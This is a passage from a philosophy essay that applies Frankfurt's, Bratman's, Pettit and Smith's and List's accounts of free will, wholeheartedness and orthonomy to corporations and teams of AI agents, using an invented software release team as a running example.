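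A wanton may have second-order desires, as long as they are all like the doctor's. Frankfurt thought that such a creature would differ significantly from a brute animal, and that for some purposes we might want to regard it as a person, but it would still be a wanton. Showing that an AI system is more than a wanton therefore requires finding a desire about which of its desires moves it to act, not just any desire about its desires.

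*Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, extends the idea of wantonness from agents to actions. An agent acts wantonly when the desire that moves it does not result from a second-order volition, as when a person scratches an itch without thinking. A team of AI agents might likewise care whether deadlines influence its security decisions but act wantonly in everything else.

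### Watson's objection and two replies

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to act on that want, so he has two conflicting desires. Calling one of them higher does not explain why it expresses what he really wants, or why he has failed when he acts against it. He might also have a third-order desire to stop fretting about his craving, and then it would be unclear which level represents him. Frankfurt had already suggested that a person can end such a series by identifying decisively with one of his first-order desires. Watson found this arbitrary, because someone who may refuse to consider third-order questions might as well refuse to consider second-order ones.

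Watson proposes distinguishing what a person values from what they merely desire. He thought that people deliberating usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and that a preference among their desires follows from the answer. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith have also criticised hierarchical accounts.

Frankfurt came to agree that a desire gains no authority just from its place in a hierarchy. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared commitment to a desire with checking a sum. Someone adding a column of figures could keep checking the total forever. It would be arbitrary to stop out of boredom, but not to stop because she is confident that further checking would give the same answer. Similarly, a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly if she commits to it without reservation, believing that further reflection would not change her mind. He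 later described this condition as satisfaction, meaning that she understands her own state of mind and has no interest in changing it. Frankfurt (2005) called the ideal behind it taking ourselves seriously. We are not prepared to accept ourselves just as we come, and we want our choices and feelings to make sense to us.

Wholeheartedness stops the regress, but an engineer could easily produce something that looks like it in an AI system. If she deletes every goal that competes with meeting the deadline, the team will pursue the deadline without reservation. Frankfurt would not call that wholehearted, because the satisfaction he has in mind comes from an appreciation of one's own condition, which the edited team lacks. The absence of conflict, which is also true of a thermostat, is therefore poor evidence of wholeheartedness.

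Michael Bratman, a philosopher of intention and planning, looked for the authority in a different kind of attitude, the policy, which is a general intention such as the intention to wear a seat belt on every journey. Bratman pointed out that people also have policies about what to count as a reason when they deliberate. A man with a violent temper may adopt a policy of not counting his desire for revenge as a reason to hit anyone. He still feels the desire and may still act on it.

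This answers Watson, because a policy determines what a person weighs in making a decision and is not just another desire to be weighed. It also connects her decisions over time, since she adopts it for future occasions and refers back to it when they arrive. For Bratman, this is why it has a better claim than a passing wish to represent where she stands. He added that she must be satisfied with the policy, meaning that it does not conflict with her other policies of this kind. Otherwise she could be as estranged from a policy left by her upbringing as the unwilling addict is from his craving.

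Groups seem more likely to have policies than to be wholehearted, since they keep minutes and standing orders that survive changes of membership. Bratman extended his account to groups, arguing that members can share a policy of giving weight to a consideration when they decide together, even if they disagree about how much it matters.

### Applbaum's free government

The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum argued in *Legitimacy* (2019) that a government has a right to rule only if it is a free agent. According to Lefkowitz's review, Applbaum holds that a legitimate government must protect its citizens' freedom over time, be a free group agent, and count its citizens among its members.

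Applbaum distinguishes an agent's external freedom from its internal freedom. A government is externally free if no other agent dominates it. It is internally free if it has three capacities, or their functional equivalents: it can consider reasons for action, choose in light of them, and do what it has chosen because it has chosen it. He calls these considering, willing and doing. Individuals can form a group with these capacities by interlocking their plans, letting someone represent them, or using procedures. The group can also lose these capacities, for example when officials lie to the legislature about what they are doing, so that the government's actions no longer follow from its choices.

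Applbaum argues that legislators have no duty to pursue whatever ends their voters prefer, because a government bound in this way could not decide which ends to pursue. His argument would rule out a government that, like the driverless taxi, reasons only about means. But choosing between ends does not require a second-order volition. The wanton addict chooses between the drug and the interview by letting the stronger desire win.

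### Lampert's argument that a group agent must be a wanton

Matthew Lampert published a reply to Applbaum in 2023, and his conference draft, *Persons, Agents, and Machines*, sets out the argument in full. He accepts that well-organised groups are rational agents with beliefs and desires of their own, but denies that any of them could be more than a rational wanton.

Lampert's first complaint is that Applbaum uses "considering" in two senses. An agent may respond to external reasons, as a goldfish does when food lands on the water, or it may step back from its own motives and endorse some and reject others. Applbaum says that a free group agent needs the second ability, but most of his evidence concerns the first. Applbaum also requires legislators to explain their reasons to each other and answer objections in good faith. This takes reflection, but Lampert replies that the individual legislators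 do it, rather than the group.

The main argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A group has a mind of its own only if its rationality lies in its procedures and is not borrowed from its members.
2. By the same standard, a group reflects on its desires only if its procedures do the reflecting.
3. A group's desires exist only as intentions that it has ratified, and each of these is either on or off.
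4. So a desire that the group has not ratified is not the group's, and a ratified one is simply what the group intends. The group has no desire from which it could stand back in order to endorse or reject it.
5. So every group agent is a wanton.

The third step comes from Pettit's remark in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a group does not form degrees of belief and desire as an animal does, but only on-off judgments and intentions. Lampert concludes that a group can at most change its mind, wanting something one day and not the next. It can never be like the unwilling addict, who has a desire and at the same moment would rather not have it.

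We should therefore model a group agent on a chess computer. People build values into institutions as programmers build a goal into the computer, and the institutions pursue those values efficiently. Lampert concludes that we should change a government's machinery until it protects the right things, rather than worry about whether the government is morally free, and that we owe the machinery no loyalty.

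### Goals that a system stores without adopting

Even for human groups, the fourth step does not follow from the third. Each intention is either present or absent, but a group can have several at once. A company can intend to meet its quarterly sales target and also resolve that the target should not influence decisions about safety. If managers still keep approving doubtful products at the end of each quarter, the company may respond by handing safety approvals to an outside inspector. The company still wants to meet the target, but it also wants that desire not to govern safety decisions, and it is acting to prevent that. Pettit's journal committee, which could not bring itself to follow its own policy, is in a similar position.

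Lampert might say that the company merely has another first-order intention, to decide about safety on engineering grounds. That would explain the resolution, but it explains the inspector less well, because the company is managing the influence of one of its own goals, like a smoker who leaves his cigarettes at home.

The third step is also doubtful for AI systems. Many of them keep rival plans, numerical scores and goals that nobody has ratified. Whether one of these is a desire of the system depends on its role in the system. A rejected proposal in a log that no agent reads has no influence, and Lampert is right that it is not something the group wants. A backup plan is not a separate desire either, since it serves the same goal as the first plan. But a goal can carry some weight in every decision without ever being the one the system officially pursues.

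Suppose the release team's only ratified goal is to ship quickly. Its software also stores a weight for security, which a developer added and the team has never voted on. The team scores three options from 0 to 1 on each goal, multiplies the scores by the weights and picks the highest total. The figures are invented:

| | Speed | Security | Total if only speed counts | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
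|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone today | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Release to a few customers today | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Wait a week | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

If only speed counted, the team would release the change to everyone. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for security, it releases the change to a few customers first. Security is the weaker goal and the team has not ratified it, yet it changes what the team does. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines a desire as a representation of a target state, a ranking of possible states, or an assignment of utility to them. On that definition, desires can vary in strength, and the team wants security to some degree.

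An AI team can therefore have a desire that it does not fully act on, which Lampert thought no group could have. This gives the team something to endorse or reject, but whether it does either is still unknown.

### Ranking goals and caring which one prevails

Ranking its goals is not enough to make the team more than a wanton. The weights in the table only determine how strongly each goal affects the choice, so they correspond to the strength of the wanton's desires. A program that picks the highest total acts on the strongest combination. The team would have no more stake in the result than the wanton addict has in whether he reaches his interview.

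A change in the weights doesn't show that the group is more than a wanton either. Suppose they move to 0.3 and 0.7, so that waiting a week now ranks first. A wanton's desires also change, as when he loses his appetite. The cause of the change matters, and there are several possible causes.

A script might raise the weight on security by a fixed amount after every customer complaint. The team would then react to complaints, but nothing in it would represent speed as a motive that should have less influence.

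A harder case is an optimising program that instead tries out different weights and keeps those that bring in the most revenue. If the program represents the team's goals and adjusts their influence on purpose, the team seems to want the security goal to prevail, although only as a means to revenue. Frankfurt's definition allows this, because he never required second-order volitions to rest on moral or even sensible grounds. The team would still be a wanton about revenue itself, because no part of the team examines that goal.

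In a third version, the reviewer in design C reads the record of past releases and finds that the deadline has been determining security decisions. It judges that the deadline should not have this influence and reduces the weight on speed. This version comes closest to the unwilling addict. But if the goal the reviewer favours always becomes the strongest, the reviewer is hard to tell apart from a program that sets weights.

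The difference would appear if the reviewer failed. The unwilling addict has a craving and also an attitude that opposes it. A team with only a single score for each goal has nothing that could oppose those scores. To care which goal prevails, it needs a second state that can differ from the weights and still affect what the team does. Engineers could look for one by locking the weights at 0.6 and 0.4. A wanton team would release the change to a few customers and go on to its next task. A team that cared might also release the change, because it had no choice, but then ask the engineers to unlock the weights, record that the deadline had decided the matter, and start security work earlier next time so that the deadline mattered less.

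Watson would point out that this second state could be just one more contender, and he would be right if the reviewer's opinion entered the total as a third weight. The team could instead adopt a policy of Bratman's kind, under which no assessor may treat the deadline as a reason when voting on security. The deadline would then be excluded from those votes, not just outweighed, but it could still affect other choices, such as which feature to build first. The rule-checker in design B only stops certain notices from going out. It leaves the assessors free to vote a change secure because the deadline is near.

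A sentence in the system's memory is not sufficient for a second-order volition either. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) discusses a simulated town whose inhabitants are language-model agents. Each begins with a paragraph describing its identity, occupation and relationships, and the agents behave fairly consistently over long periods, partly because of this stored text. A developer could easily add to one agent's paragraph that she wishes she cared less about being popular. The agent might then talk about this wish whenever someone asked, but it would be a second-order volition only if it also affected how much she did for the sake of popularity, or what she did when her desire for popularity prevailed.

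Few researchers seem to have looked for second-order volitions in AI systems. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) follows Frankfurt in treating self-reflection, including the ability to change oneself by evaluating oneself, as a condition for being a person. Ward found work on whether language models know facts about themselves and can predict their own behaviour, but knew of no tests of this kind of reflection. He says such tests would be useful because arguments about the dangers of AI often assume that a system's goals are fixed, whereas a system that reflected on its goals might change them. A developer who has chosen a system's goals carefully might well prefer it to remain a wanton, so that it doesn't reconsider them.

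### Whether the reflection is borrowed

Lampert's first two steps would still count against a team whose reviewer does all the reflecting. He thinks designers can build rationality into a group's procedures, for example by requiring that its judgments be logically consistent. Applbaum adds that a legislature's texts must also obey the rules of grammar and arithmetic. Lampert believes designers cannot build in reflection this way. But his argument is the claim about on-or-off intentions, so he needs another if that claim fails.

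Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, give a different account of how a group depends on its members. Their example is Acme, an invented chemical manufacturer committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. When Acme's directors consider a new product, they reason from Acme's commitments and set aside their own. They may vote to drop the environmental commitment even though all of them are keen environmentalists. Acme uses its directors' intelligence, but the conclusion follows from Acme's point of view. Similarly, a person's decisions are her own even though they depend on events in her brain.

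So members can reflect on the group's behalf, starting from its commitments and under procedures that put their conclusions into effect. This is a third possibility, besides reflection that a procedure carries out mechanically and reflection that belongs to the members alone. Szigeti would reject it because he thinks that only individuals reason, but Lampert would find it harder to reject because he already grants that groups have minds of their own. The reviewer in design C would be reflecting on the team's behalf if it assessed the deadline's influence by the team's recorded commitments. If it reduced the weight on speed because its own training had made it cautious, the preference would be the reviewer's own.

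### Corporations that revise their commitments

Defenders of corporate free will often respond to a different objection from Lampert's. Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, answers the worry that corporations are puppets controlled by others. She replies that a corporation acts from its own "actional springs", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Ish Haji. Its actions come from commitments that have developed within it, and it responds to reasons. A commitment that outsiders forced on a corporation against its existing ones would not count as its own, any more than one that a person acquired through brainwashing.

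Hess also describes how a company can reject or affirm one of its commitments. Suppose Acme's new methods turn out to damage the environment. One or more members may notice and deliberately change what they and others do, guided partly by commitments Acme already has. If they notice but do nothing, Acme itself has not discovered the damage. The change can also happen without anyone intending it. Information about the damage builds up in the company's files, the costs rise, departments respond piecemeal, and eventually Acme has good environmental habits again.

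The first process could involve a second-order volition, if the members act because they judge that Acme's desire for profit has had too much influence. The second probably does not, because Acme's conduct improves without Acme ever taking a view of its own motives. The wanton addict might gradually lose his addiction in much the same way. Both processes may make a corporation free in Hess's sense, because she asks whether its commitments are its own and respond to reasons. Frankfurt would also ask whether the corporation wants those commitments to move it to act.

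List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, goes further than Hess by requiring that the agent could have done otherwise. He sets three conditions for free will:

- Intentional agency: the agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: the agent sometimes has two or more courses of action open to it.
- Causal control: its intentions, and not merely some lower-level physical process, make the difference to what it does.

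List argues that a system running on a deterministic program can still meet the second condition, because what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose the release team's record reads "undecided" on two mornings, but some internal number differs between them. The full internal details make a release inevitable on the first morning and a refusal inevitable on the second. At the level of the team's judgments and intentions, however, "undecided" can lead to either, and List thinks this is the level that matters for choice.

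He says an intention causally controls an action if the action would not have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. Suppose nine assessors vote seven to two to release a change. The team would still have released it if any one assessor had voted differently, but would not have released it without intending to. The team's intention therefore explains the action better than any single vote does.

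List concludes that typical companies, courts and states have free will. This does not contradict Lampert, because none of List's three conditions requires an attitude to one's own desires. List thinks that chimpanzees and other primates probably meet all three, but Frankfurt counts every non-human animal as a wanton, so a chimpanzee could have free will on List's account but not on Frankfurt's. List also says that groups that meet all three conditions must have free will in the weaker sense of philosophers who drop the second, the requirement of alternatives. This does not follow for Frankfurt's account, which drops that requirement but adds second-order volitions.

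### Corporate guilt

Björnsson and Hess come closer to answering Lampert, because guilt is partly an attitude to one's own motives. Many philosophers think that full moral responsibility requires the ability to feel guilt. Björnsson and Hess argue that if a corporation can have the equivalents of beliefs and desires, then it can also have whatever part of guilt responsibility requires. They begin from what guilt involves:

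- the belief that one is to blame for something bad because it resulted from one's ill will or lack of proper regard;
- attention to that fact;
- sadness or regret, perhaps with anger at oneself;
- a readiness to accept blame and to compensate the victims;
- a readiness to change one's ways.

These reactions must also be at least partly non-strategic. The "crocodile tears" in the paper's title are purely strategic reactions, such as a company's apology made only because its lawyers expect it to reduce the damages.

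The first item requires the guilty agent to judge that its own lack of regard led to the harm. The last requires that judgment to affect the agent. Together they come close to a second-order volition, because an agent that wants to stop giving other people's safety too little weight wants its desires to move it differently. If a company can be in a state that plays this role, Lampert is wrong that every group agent must be a wanton.

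Suppose a flawed change by the release team exposes customers' private data. A script that sends an apology after every such incident has none of the features above except, perhaps, an outward show of regret. The case would be stronger if the team traced the flaw to the influence of its deadline, recorded this as its own fault, changed how much weight it gives deadlines in later votes, and did the same after a flaw that no customer noticed. The last condition matters most, because a team that reforms only when someone is watching may simply want to avoid complaints.

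Björnsson and Hess set aside what guilt feels like. They suspect that companies can perform many of the functions associated with consciousness, such as making information available throughout the organisation, and they do not see what the feeling itself would add to moral responsibility. List, too, separates free will from consciousness, and he thinks that groups have no experiences. Someone who holds that caring about one's desires must involve feeling can therefore accept Lampert's conclusion even if his argument fails. Lampert himself asks for "a sense of its own agency", which might mean a feeling or only that the group represents itself as having a stake in the conflict. According to Björnsson and Hess, Acme does represent itself in this way, because the commitments that guide it include positions about its own commitments, options and capacities.

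### Functional free will in language-model agents

In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applies List's three conditions to agents built on language models and argues that they have what he calls functional free will. An entity has it if we cannot understand and predict its behaviour without supposing that it has goals, faces real alternatives and acts on its intentions. Martela distinguishes this from physical free will, in which intentions would alter chains of physical causes, and he does not ascribe physical free will to AI.

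Martela discusses Voyager, a language-model agent that explores, gathers materials and makes tools in the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. He argues that the only workable way to explain the behaviour of either is to treat it as an agent with goals that chooses between alternatives. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks this result applies broadly to current agents of this type. He does not think that free will alone makes them morally responsible, though he regards it as a step in that direction.

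List is more cautious and sets out criteria without claiming that any existing AI system meets them. He rejects the contrast between functional and physical free will, which could suggest that the functional kind is second-rate, and holds that free will is always a matter of how a system works as an agent. He also does not attribute free will to a simple chess computer, since we can explain its moves just as well by a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position. Lampert's model for a group agent would therefore fail List's test, although the companies that Lampert compares to it would pass.

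Martela's test depends on what an observer must assume to predict behaviour. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that deciding whether a system is an agent requires considering its architecture as well as its behaviour. Spitenik, a fictional drone, illustrates the problem because it has only the architecture its inventor imagines. Keshet would reject the result for Voyager as well, on the ground that a language model does not own its outputs as commitments, however useful it may be to describe it as choosing.

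Even if both agents pass, the test does not check for what distinguishes a person from a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. Spitenik may choose its route, timing and method, and switch to a better plan, without having any attitude toward its desire to kill. The same is true of Voyager, whose developers gave it the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible. One component proposes tasks that serve this aim, and another, the critic, checks whether the agent has completed them. The critic can report that the agent failed to make an iron pickaxe, but it cannot assess whether the desire for new discoveries has too much influence on what the agent does.

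Researchers could extend Martela's method to cover this by giving Voyager a second aim, such as protecting a village, and arranging the game so that the quickest way to discover something new is to dismantle the villagers' houses. If Voyager weighed the two aims and chose, that would confirm what Martela already believes. Evidence of a second-order volition would require more. For instance, after taking a house apart, Voyager might start storing spare materials so that its curiosity would not lead it to the village again.

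## Orthonomy: being governed by one's own normative beliefs

Frankfurt's account concerns what an agent wants to want. When the release team reopens q, however, it is reconsidering a belief, and its wishes seem irrelevant. The team may want to believe that the change is secure, because a secure change can go out today, but it should ask whether it ought to believe this, given the evidence. A belief about what one ought to believe, want or do is a normative belief. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give such beliefs the authority that Frankfurt gave to higher-order desires. They call the resulting ideal orthonomy, or right rule, from the Greek *orthos*, meaning correct.

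### Wanting to believe something

Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, object that Frankfurt's hierarchy does not extend to beliefs. On his account, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. The parallel claim would be that a belief is her own if she wants to have it and wants it to guide her actions, but that sounds more like wishful thinking. Replacing the higher-order desire with a higher-order belief does not help either. A belief would then be her own if she believes that she has it and that it guides what she does. But many of a person's convictions have no bearing on action, except when she talks about them, and she may not know she has some of them. People with racist beliefs, for example, often deny having them and explain away the things they say and do.

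They also object that the hierarchy confuses the attitudes a person has with the attitudes she approves of. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire for drink not to move her. But the desire can still be a central part of who she is, and she would be disingenuous to disown it.

Sayre-McCord and Smith propose that an attitude is a person's own if it is stable. They distinguish how strongly someone holds a belief, which shows in how much she would bet on it, from how well the belief survives experience, new information and reflection. A mother may be equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but nothing would change her mind about her son. Only her belief about her son is robust enough to be part of her outlook on the world. The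 same is true of desires. A student who comes home from college every couple of months with a new diet and new politics has few convictions of her own, however fervent she is each time.

Stability is not a merit in itself. A belief can be robust because it has stood up to the evidence, like an expert's, or because the believer ignores the evidence, as the mother does with her son. Someone who closely follows changing evidence will have fragile beliefs without being at fault. The sequential priority rule would make the release team's judgments extremely robust, since no new evidence could ever reopen them. On this account, q would then be the team's own view, even though the team had never examined it and held it for much the same reason that the mother believes in her son.

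Sayre-McCord and Smith use normative belief to explain when an agent governs itself. They argue against Bratman, who gave authority to policies about what to treat as a reason. If someone can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it is no reason at all, the policy gives the desire no special standing. If this is impossible, that is probably because having the policy amounts to believing that the desire provides a reason. In both cases the belief matters more than the policy. On their view, to value something is to desire it and believe that it is good. Someone who wants a certain desire to move her, but thinks the desire would not survive careful reflection, does not value what the desire is for.

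### Partners in reasoning

Pettit and Smith had earlier reached normative belief by thinking about conversation. In *Freedom in Belief and Desire* (1996), they ask what we take for granted when we try to settle a question with another person. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a footbridge can carry a crowd. One points to a corroded bolt and expects the other to change her mind or explain why the bolt doesn't matter. This makes sense only on three assumptions about her:

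1. Norms apply to her belief, so there is something she ought to believe about the bridge, given the evidence.
2. She can recognise what those norms require.
3. She can respond as they require, by changing her belief if necessary.

If no norm applied, the engineers would merely differ, as people do over whether they like olives. Showing one of them the bolt would also be pointless if she could not recognise the norm.

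The ability to respond is easier to overlook, because a partner can seem thoroughly reasonable without it. The engineer might inspect the bolt, agree that it counts against the bridge and that she ought to doubt the bridge's safety, and still believe exactly what she believed before. If she did this with every belief she examined, her opinions might still be useful, provided they were usually right, but other people could not reason with her. They could use her opinions only as they use a clock. The owner of a clock that runs five minutes slow resets it or adds five minutes, and a colleague who knew she was always too optimistic about bridges could make a similar allowance.

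All of this concerns what she is able to do, so an occasional failure does not disqualify her. An engineer who is too proud to give way this afternoon could still have done so, and her colleague can reproach her for refusing.

Pettit and Smith extend the argument to desire and action. When we try to talk a friend out of driving home drunk, we assume that she ought to care more about other people's lives than about the taxi fare, that she can see this, and that she can leave the car behind. They conclude that anyone who argues seriously with someone already treats them as free and responsible in both belief and desire.

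### Conflict and coincidence

An earlier paper by Pettit and Smith, *Practical Unreason* (1993), examines what it takes for an agent to respond to its own judgment. An agent that deliberates reaches conclusions about what is best, and it also has desires that move it. The two ought to match. O'Shea explains in *Autonomy and Orthonomy* that an agent's values should produce its desires, and that each desire should be as strong as the corresponding value is in the agent's deliberation. The agent only has to avoid disorders that disrupt this match, such as weakness of will, compulsion and whim. It does not have to examine every desire or endorse it from a higher level.

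A person's desires can openly conflict with her beliefs about what she ought to do. A coward, for example, concludes that she ought to go back into the burning house, but her desire for safety is stronger and she stays on the lawn.

Orthonomy can also fail when judgment and desire agree only by coincidence. Suppose a man judges that he ought to visit his sick father for his father's sake, but visits him only because he wants to borrow his father's car. He does what he thinks best, but if his father had sold the car, he would have stayed at home while still believing just as firmly that he ought to go.

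Both failures can occur in the release team, which scores its options on speed and security. Suppose the team has concluded, and recorded, that speed should have a weight of 0.3 and security 0.7, but the software that picks the option still uses 0.6 and 0.4. For the change described before, the two sets of weights lead to different choices. For a second change, in which releasing to a few customers is safer, they lead to the same one:

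| | Speed | Security | Total with the weights the team judges right (0.3 and 0.7) | Total with the weights in use (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone today | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Release to a few customers today | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Wait a week | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

With the first change, the team judges that it should wait but releases to a few customers anyway. With the second, it does what it judges best, so an observer who saw only this case would think that its judgment controlled what it did. The observer could test this by altering the judgment. If the team came to think that only security mattered, it would conclude that it should wait, but it would still release the second change to a few customers, because its conclusion doesn't affect the weights.

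Frankfurt's willing addict is another case of coincidence if he also judges that taking the drug is best. His craving would move him whatever he judged, so by the standard of *Practical Unreason* his judgment does not govern him.

### Self-rule and right rule

Autonomy means self-rule. On many accounts, including those that build on Frankfurt's hierarchy, people can be autonomous even if their aims are foolish or wicked, as long as the aims are in the right sense their own. Pettit and Smith think this makes autonomy a poor ideal. Like Watson, they deny that higher-order desires have special authority, since such a desire may be a hang-up or a product of conditioning. O'Shea gives the example of someone who wants to act on her desire to become a missionary, but only because of a passing whim, muddled thinking or pressure from her religious community.

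How much orthonomy differs from autonomy depends on whether it is defined narrowly or broadly. In the narrow version, an agent's desires follow its conclusions about what is best. O'Shea points out that defenders of autonomy have little reason to object to this, and that many already include it in their accounts. In the broad version, the conclusions themselves must also respond to reasons. A woman who becomes a missionary because she has calmly concluded that she ought to is orthonomous in the narrow sense. She is orthonomous in the broad sense only if she would have concluded otherwise had the reasons been different, for instance if she had learned that the mission harmed its converts.

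An old worry about the broad version is that if being well governed means following reasons that hold whatever one happens to want, the self seems to have no role in self-government. Isaiah Berlin feared that tyrants would use such ideas to force people to do what their "rational selves" supposedly wanted. The historian Noel Annan defended people's right to go their own way "even if it is to hell".

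O'Shea thinks the conflict is between rival accounts of autonomy. An agent controlled by whatever desires it happens to have does not govern itself either, so the ability to respond to reasons is part of self-rule. Pettit and Smith first presented orthonomy as an unorthodox kind of autonomy and only later stressed its opposition to autonomy. Berlin's worry is about what others may do to a person in the name of her rationality. This is a good reason for governments not to enforce orthonomy, but it does not count against orthonomy as a description of an agent that governs itself well.

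### A committee that keeps voting the old way

Groups can also fail to do what they judge they ought to do. In Plato's *Republic*, the constitution of a city resembles the constitution of a soul, and Pettit, in *Akrasia, collective and individual*, argues that something close to this analogy helps to explain akrasia, the Greek word for a lack of self-control. His example is the editorial committee of an academic journal. Its three editors decide everything by majority vote, and three questions come up over the year. Should they promise subscribers to hold the price for five years? Should they publish whatever the outside reviewers accept? Should they treat technical papers, which are expensive to produce, like any others? The editors vote as follows:

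| | Hold the price | Accept the reviewers' decisions | Treat technical papers equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Editor 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Editor 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The journal can afford any two of these policies. It cannot commit to all three, because the reviewers might accept more technical papers than the fixed price would pay for. So far this is the discursive dilemma again. Suppose the editors notice the clash and discuss it. They have already made the promise to subscribers and do not want to give up independent review, so all three agree that the committee should stop treating technical papers equally. But when the next technical paper arrives, Editors 1 and 2 vote to treat it like any other.

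This can happen even if neither editor is confused. Each may like technical papers and find it hard to vote against one. Only one of them has to switch for the committee to keep to its conclusion, so each can also hope that the other will. Both may regret the result, and the committee may still repeat it from one issue of the journal to the next.

The committee is weak-willed only because its conduct violates a standard it accepts. Before the editors noticed the clash, their judgments were just as inconsistent, but the committee was not violating its own standard, because it had not yet concluded what it ought to do. It also would not be weak-willed if the editors had decided that technical papers mattered more than the promise and written to subscribers to withdraw it, because they would then have changed their minds. An outsider can therefore remind the weak-willed committee's editors of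 what they concluded, and they have to admit that she is right. The same argument would be useless with a program that merely produced inconsistent outputs.

The sequential priority rule would have prevented this kind of failure. After accepting the first two policies, the committee would have rejected the third automatically, without anyone judging that it should. A group that uses such a rule cannot be weak-willed about consistency, because it makes no judgment about consistency that it could then fail to act on. If a group can be weak-willed in this way, that is some evidence that it has normative beliefs.

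It is only limited evidence. Pettit and Smith require that an agent be able to respond, so it matters whether the committee usually keeps to its conclusions and lapsed this time, or has never kept to one. In the second case, it would resemble the engineer who examines every belief and revises none. An observer cannot tell which case applies from a single vote, but she probably could from several years of minutes.

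The belief that the policy should change might be the committee's or only the three editors'. If they adopted it as a resolution, they expressed it in the committee's authorised voice, which makes it the committee's belief. Szigeti would still attribute the weakness to Editors 1 and 2.

People describe governments in similar terms. *Weakness of Political Will* (2024) develops an account of weakness of will for governments and other political groups, modelled on the traditional view of weakness in individuals. According to this account, someone who blames a government's inaction on a "lack of political will" is accusing it of a form of akrasia, not just of making the wrong choice.

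### Whether anyone could reason with the release team

Suppose a customer writes to the release team to say that the change it has listed as secure exposes passwords. Whether she can reason with the team depends on the three conditions. In all three designs, the norms of evidence apply to q, provided that the team has judgments at all, because q can be well or badly supported. The designs differ in whether any part of the team can recognise that support is lacking, and in what happens afterwards:

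| | Does any part of the team recognise that q is badly supported? | Does the team's judgment respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Design A (advisory critic) | The critic recognises a weak case in the draft, but not that the team ought to give up q | No, although the draft may change |
| Design B (rule-checker) | No, it recognises only a vote against security | No, although the notice does not go out |
| Design C (reviewer that can reopen judgments) | Yes, if it weighs evidence as well as consistency | Yes, if the assessors follow through |

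Design A is close to the engineer who examines her beliefs but never revises them. The critic may understand the customer's letter and write an excellent comment while the record still lists the change as secure. The customer can still rely on the team's security verdicts, as she relies on a clock, if they are usually accurate.

With design B, the team's conduct conforms to its policy, and not by coincidence, since the team would send different notices if the company changed the policy. But this conformity doesn't come from any judgment by the team about what it ought to do. The rule-checker would still block a notice if the vote against security were an obvious mistake, and the customer's letter would affect the rule-checker only if it led an assessor to change its vote. Whether a rule that outsiders wrote could become the team's own is a separate question.

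In design C, the reviewer can make the second-order normative judgment that the team ought to reconsider q, and the procedure then makes the assessors reconsider it. As originally described, however, the reviewer reads only the record. It would discover there that q clashes with the team's other judgments, but it would see a customer's letter only if someone entered the letter in the record. A team could therefore be well governed by the standard of consistency and still miss what outsiders say. To reason with them, it also needs a way to take in their objections.

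The release team in design C could also be weak-willed. All three assessors might agree that the team should give up q, yet two might vote for q again the next time, because each answers the question about security from its own evidence and leaves it to the others to consider the team's commitments. An engineer could prevent this by letting the reviewer overrule the assessors, but they would then lose the chance to find that the reviewer was wrong.

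The test for coincidence applies here too. Engineers could change only the reviewer's finding, keeping the evidence the same, so that it reported a weak case for p in one run and for q in another. If the assessors reopened whichever judgment the reviewer named, its findings would govern what they reconsidered. If they reopened q whatever the reviewer reported, their agreement with it when it named q would be a coincidence.

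### List on normative judgment in artificial systems

An agent needs rather little to act on goals. List holds that adult humans can also reason about what they ought to do, and he asks whether corporations and AI systems could too. The question matters to him because, if a system makes important decisions by itself and no human is fully responsible for the results, the people it harms may have nobody to seek redress from.

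He therefore sets three requirements that an artificial system must meet before we treat it as fit to bear responsibility. It must be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and to respond to those judgments. It must have access to the information it needs to make them. And it must have control over the choice. Suppose the release team maintains the software in hospital drug pumps. It would need to be able to judge that sending out a poorly tested change would be wrong, and to hold the change back for that reason. It would also need to know that the customers are hospitals. If another program sent out every change at midnight whatever the team decided, the team would lack control.

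List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents, or a legal arrangement transfers liability for what they do, or both. He has in mind systems that move around in uncontrolled environments, such as driverless cars, and some medical, financial and military systems that make important decisions without a human. An automated train in a tunnel does not raise the same problem, because any harm would mostly be confined to the tunnel.

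The ability to make normative judgments and respond to them corresponds to what Pettit and Smith expect of a partner in reasoning. List also requires information and control, because he is concerned with responsibility for harm, but the normative judgments he asks for are about actions. A system could believe "It would be wrong to release this change" without having any attitude towards its own attitudes, whereas "We ought not to go on believing q" is a second-order belief. Sayre-McCord and Smith likewise hold that an agent can value things without having any higher-order attitudes. A system could therefore be orthonomous in its actions, at least in the narrow sense, without examining its own beliefs.

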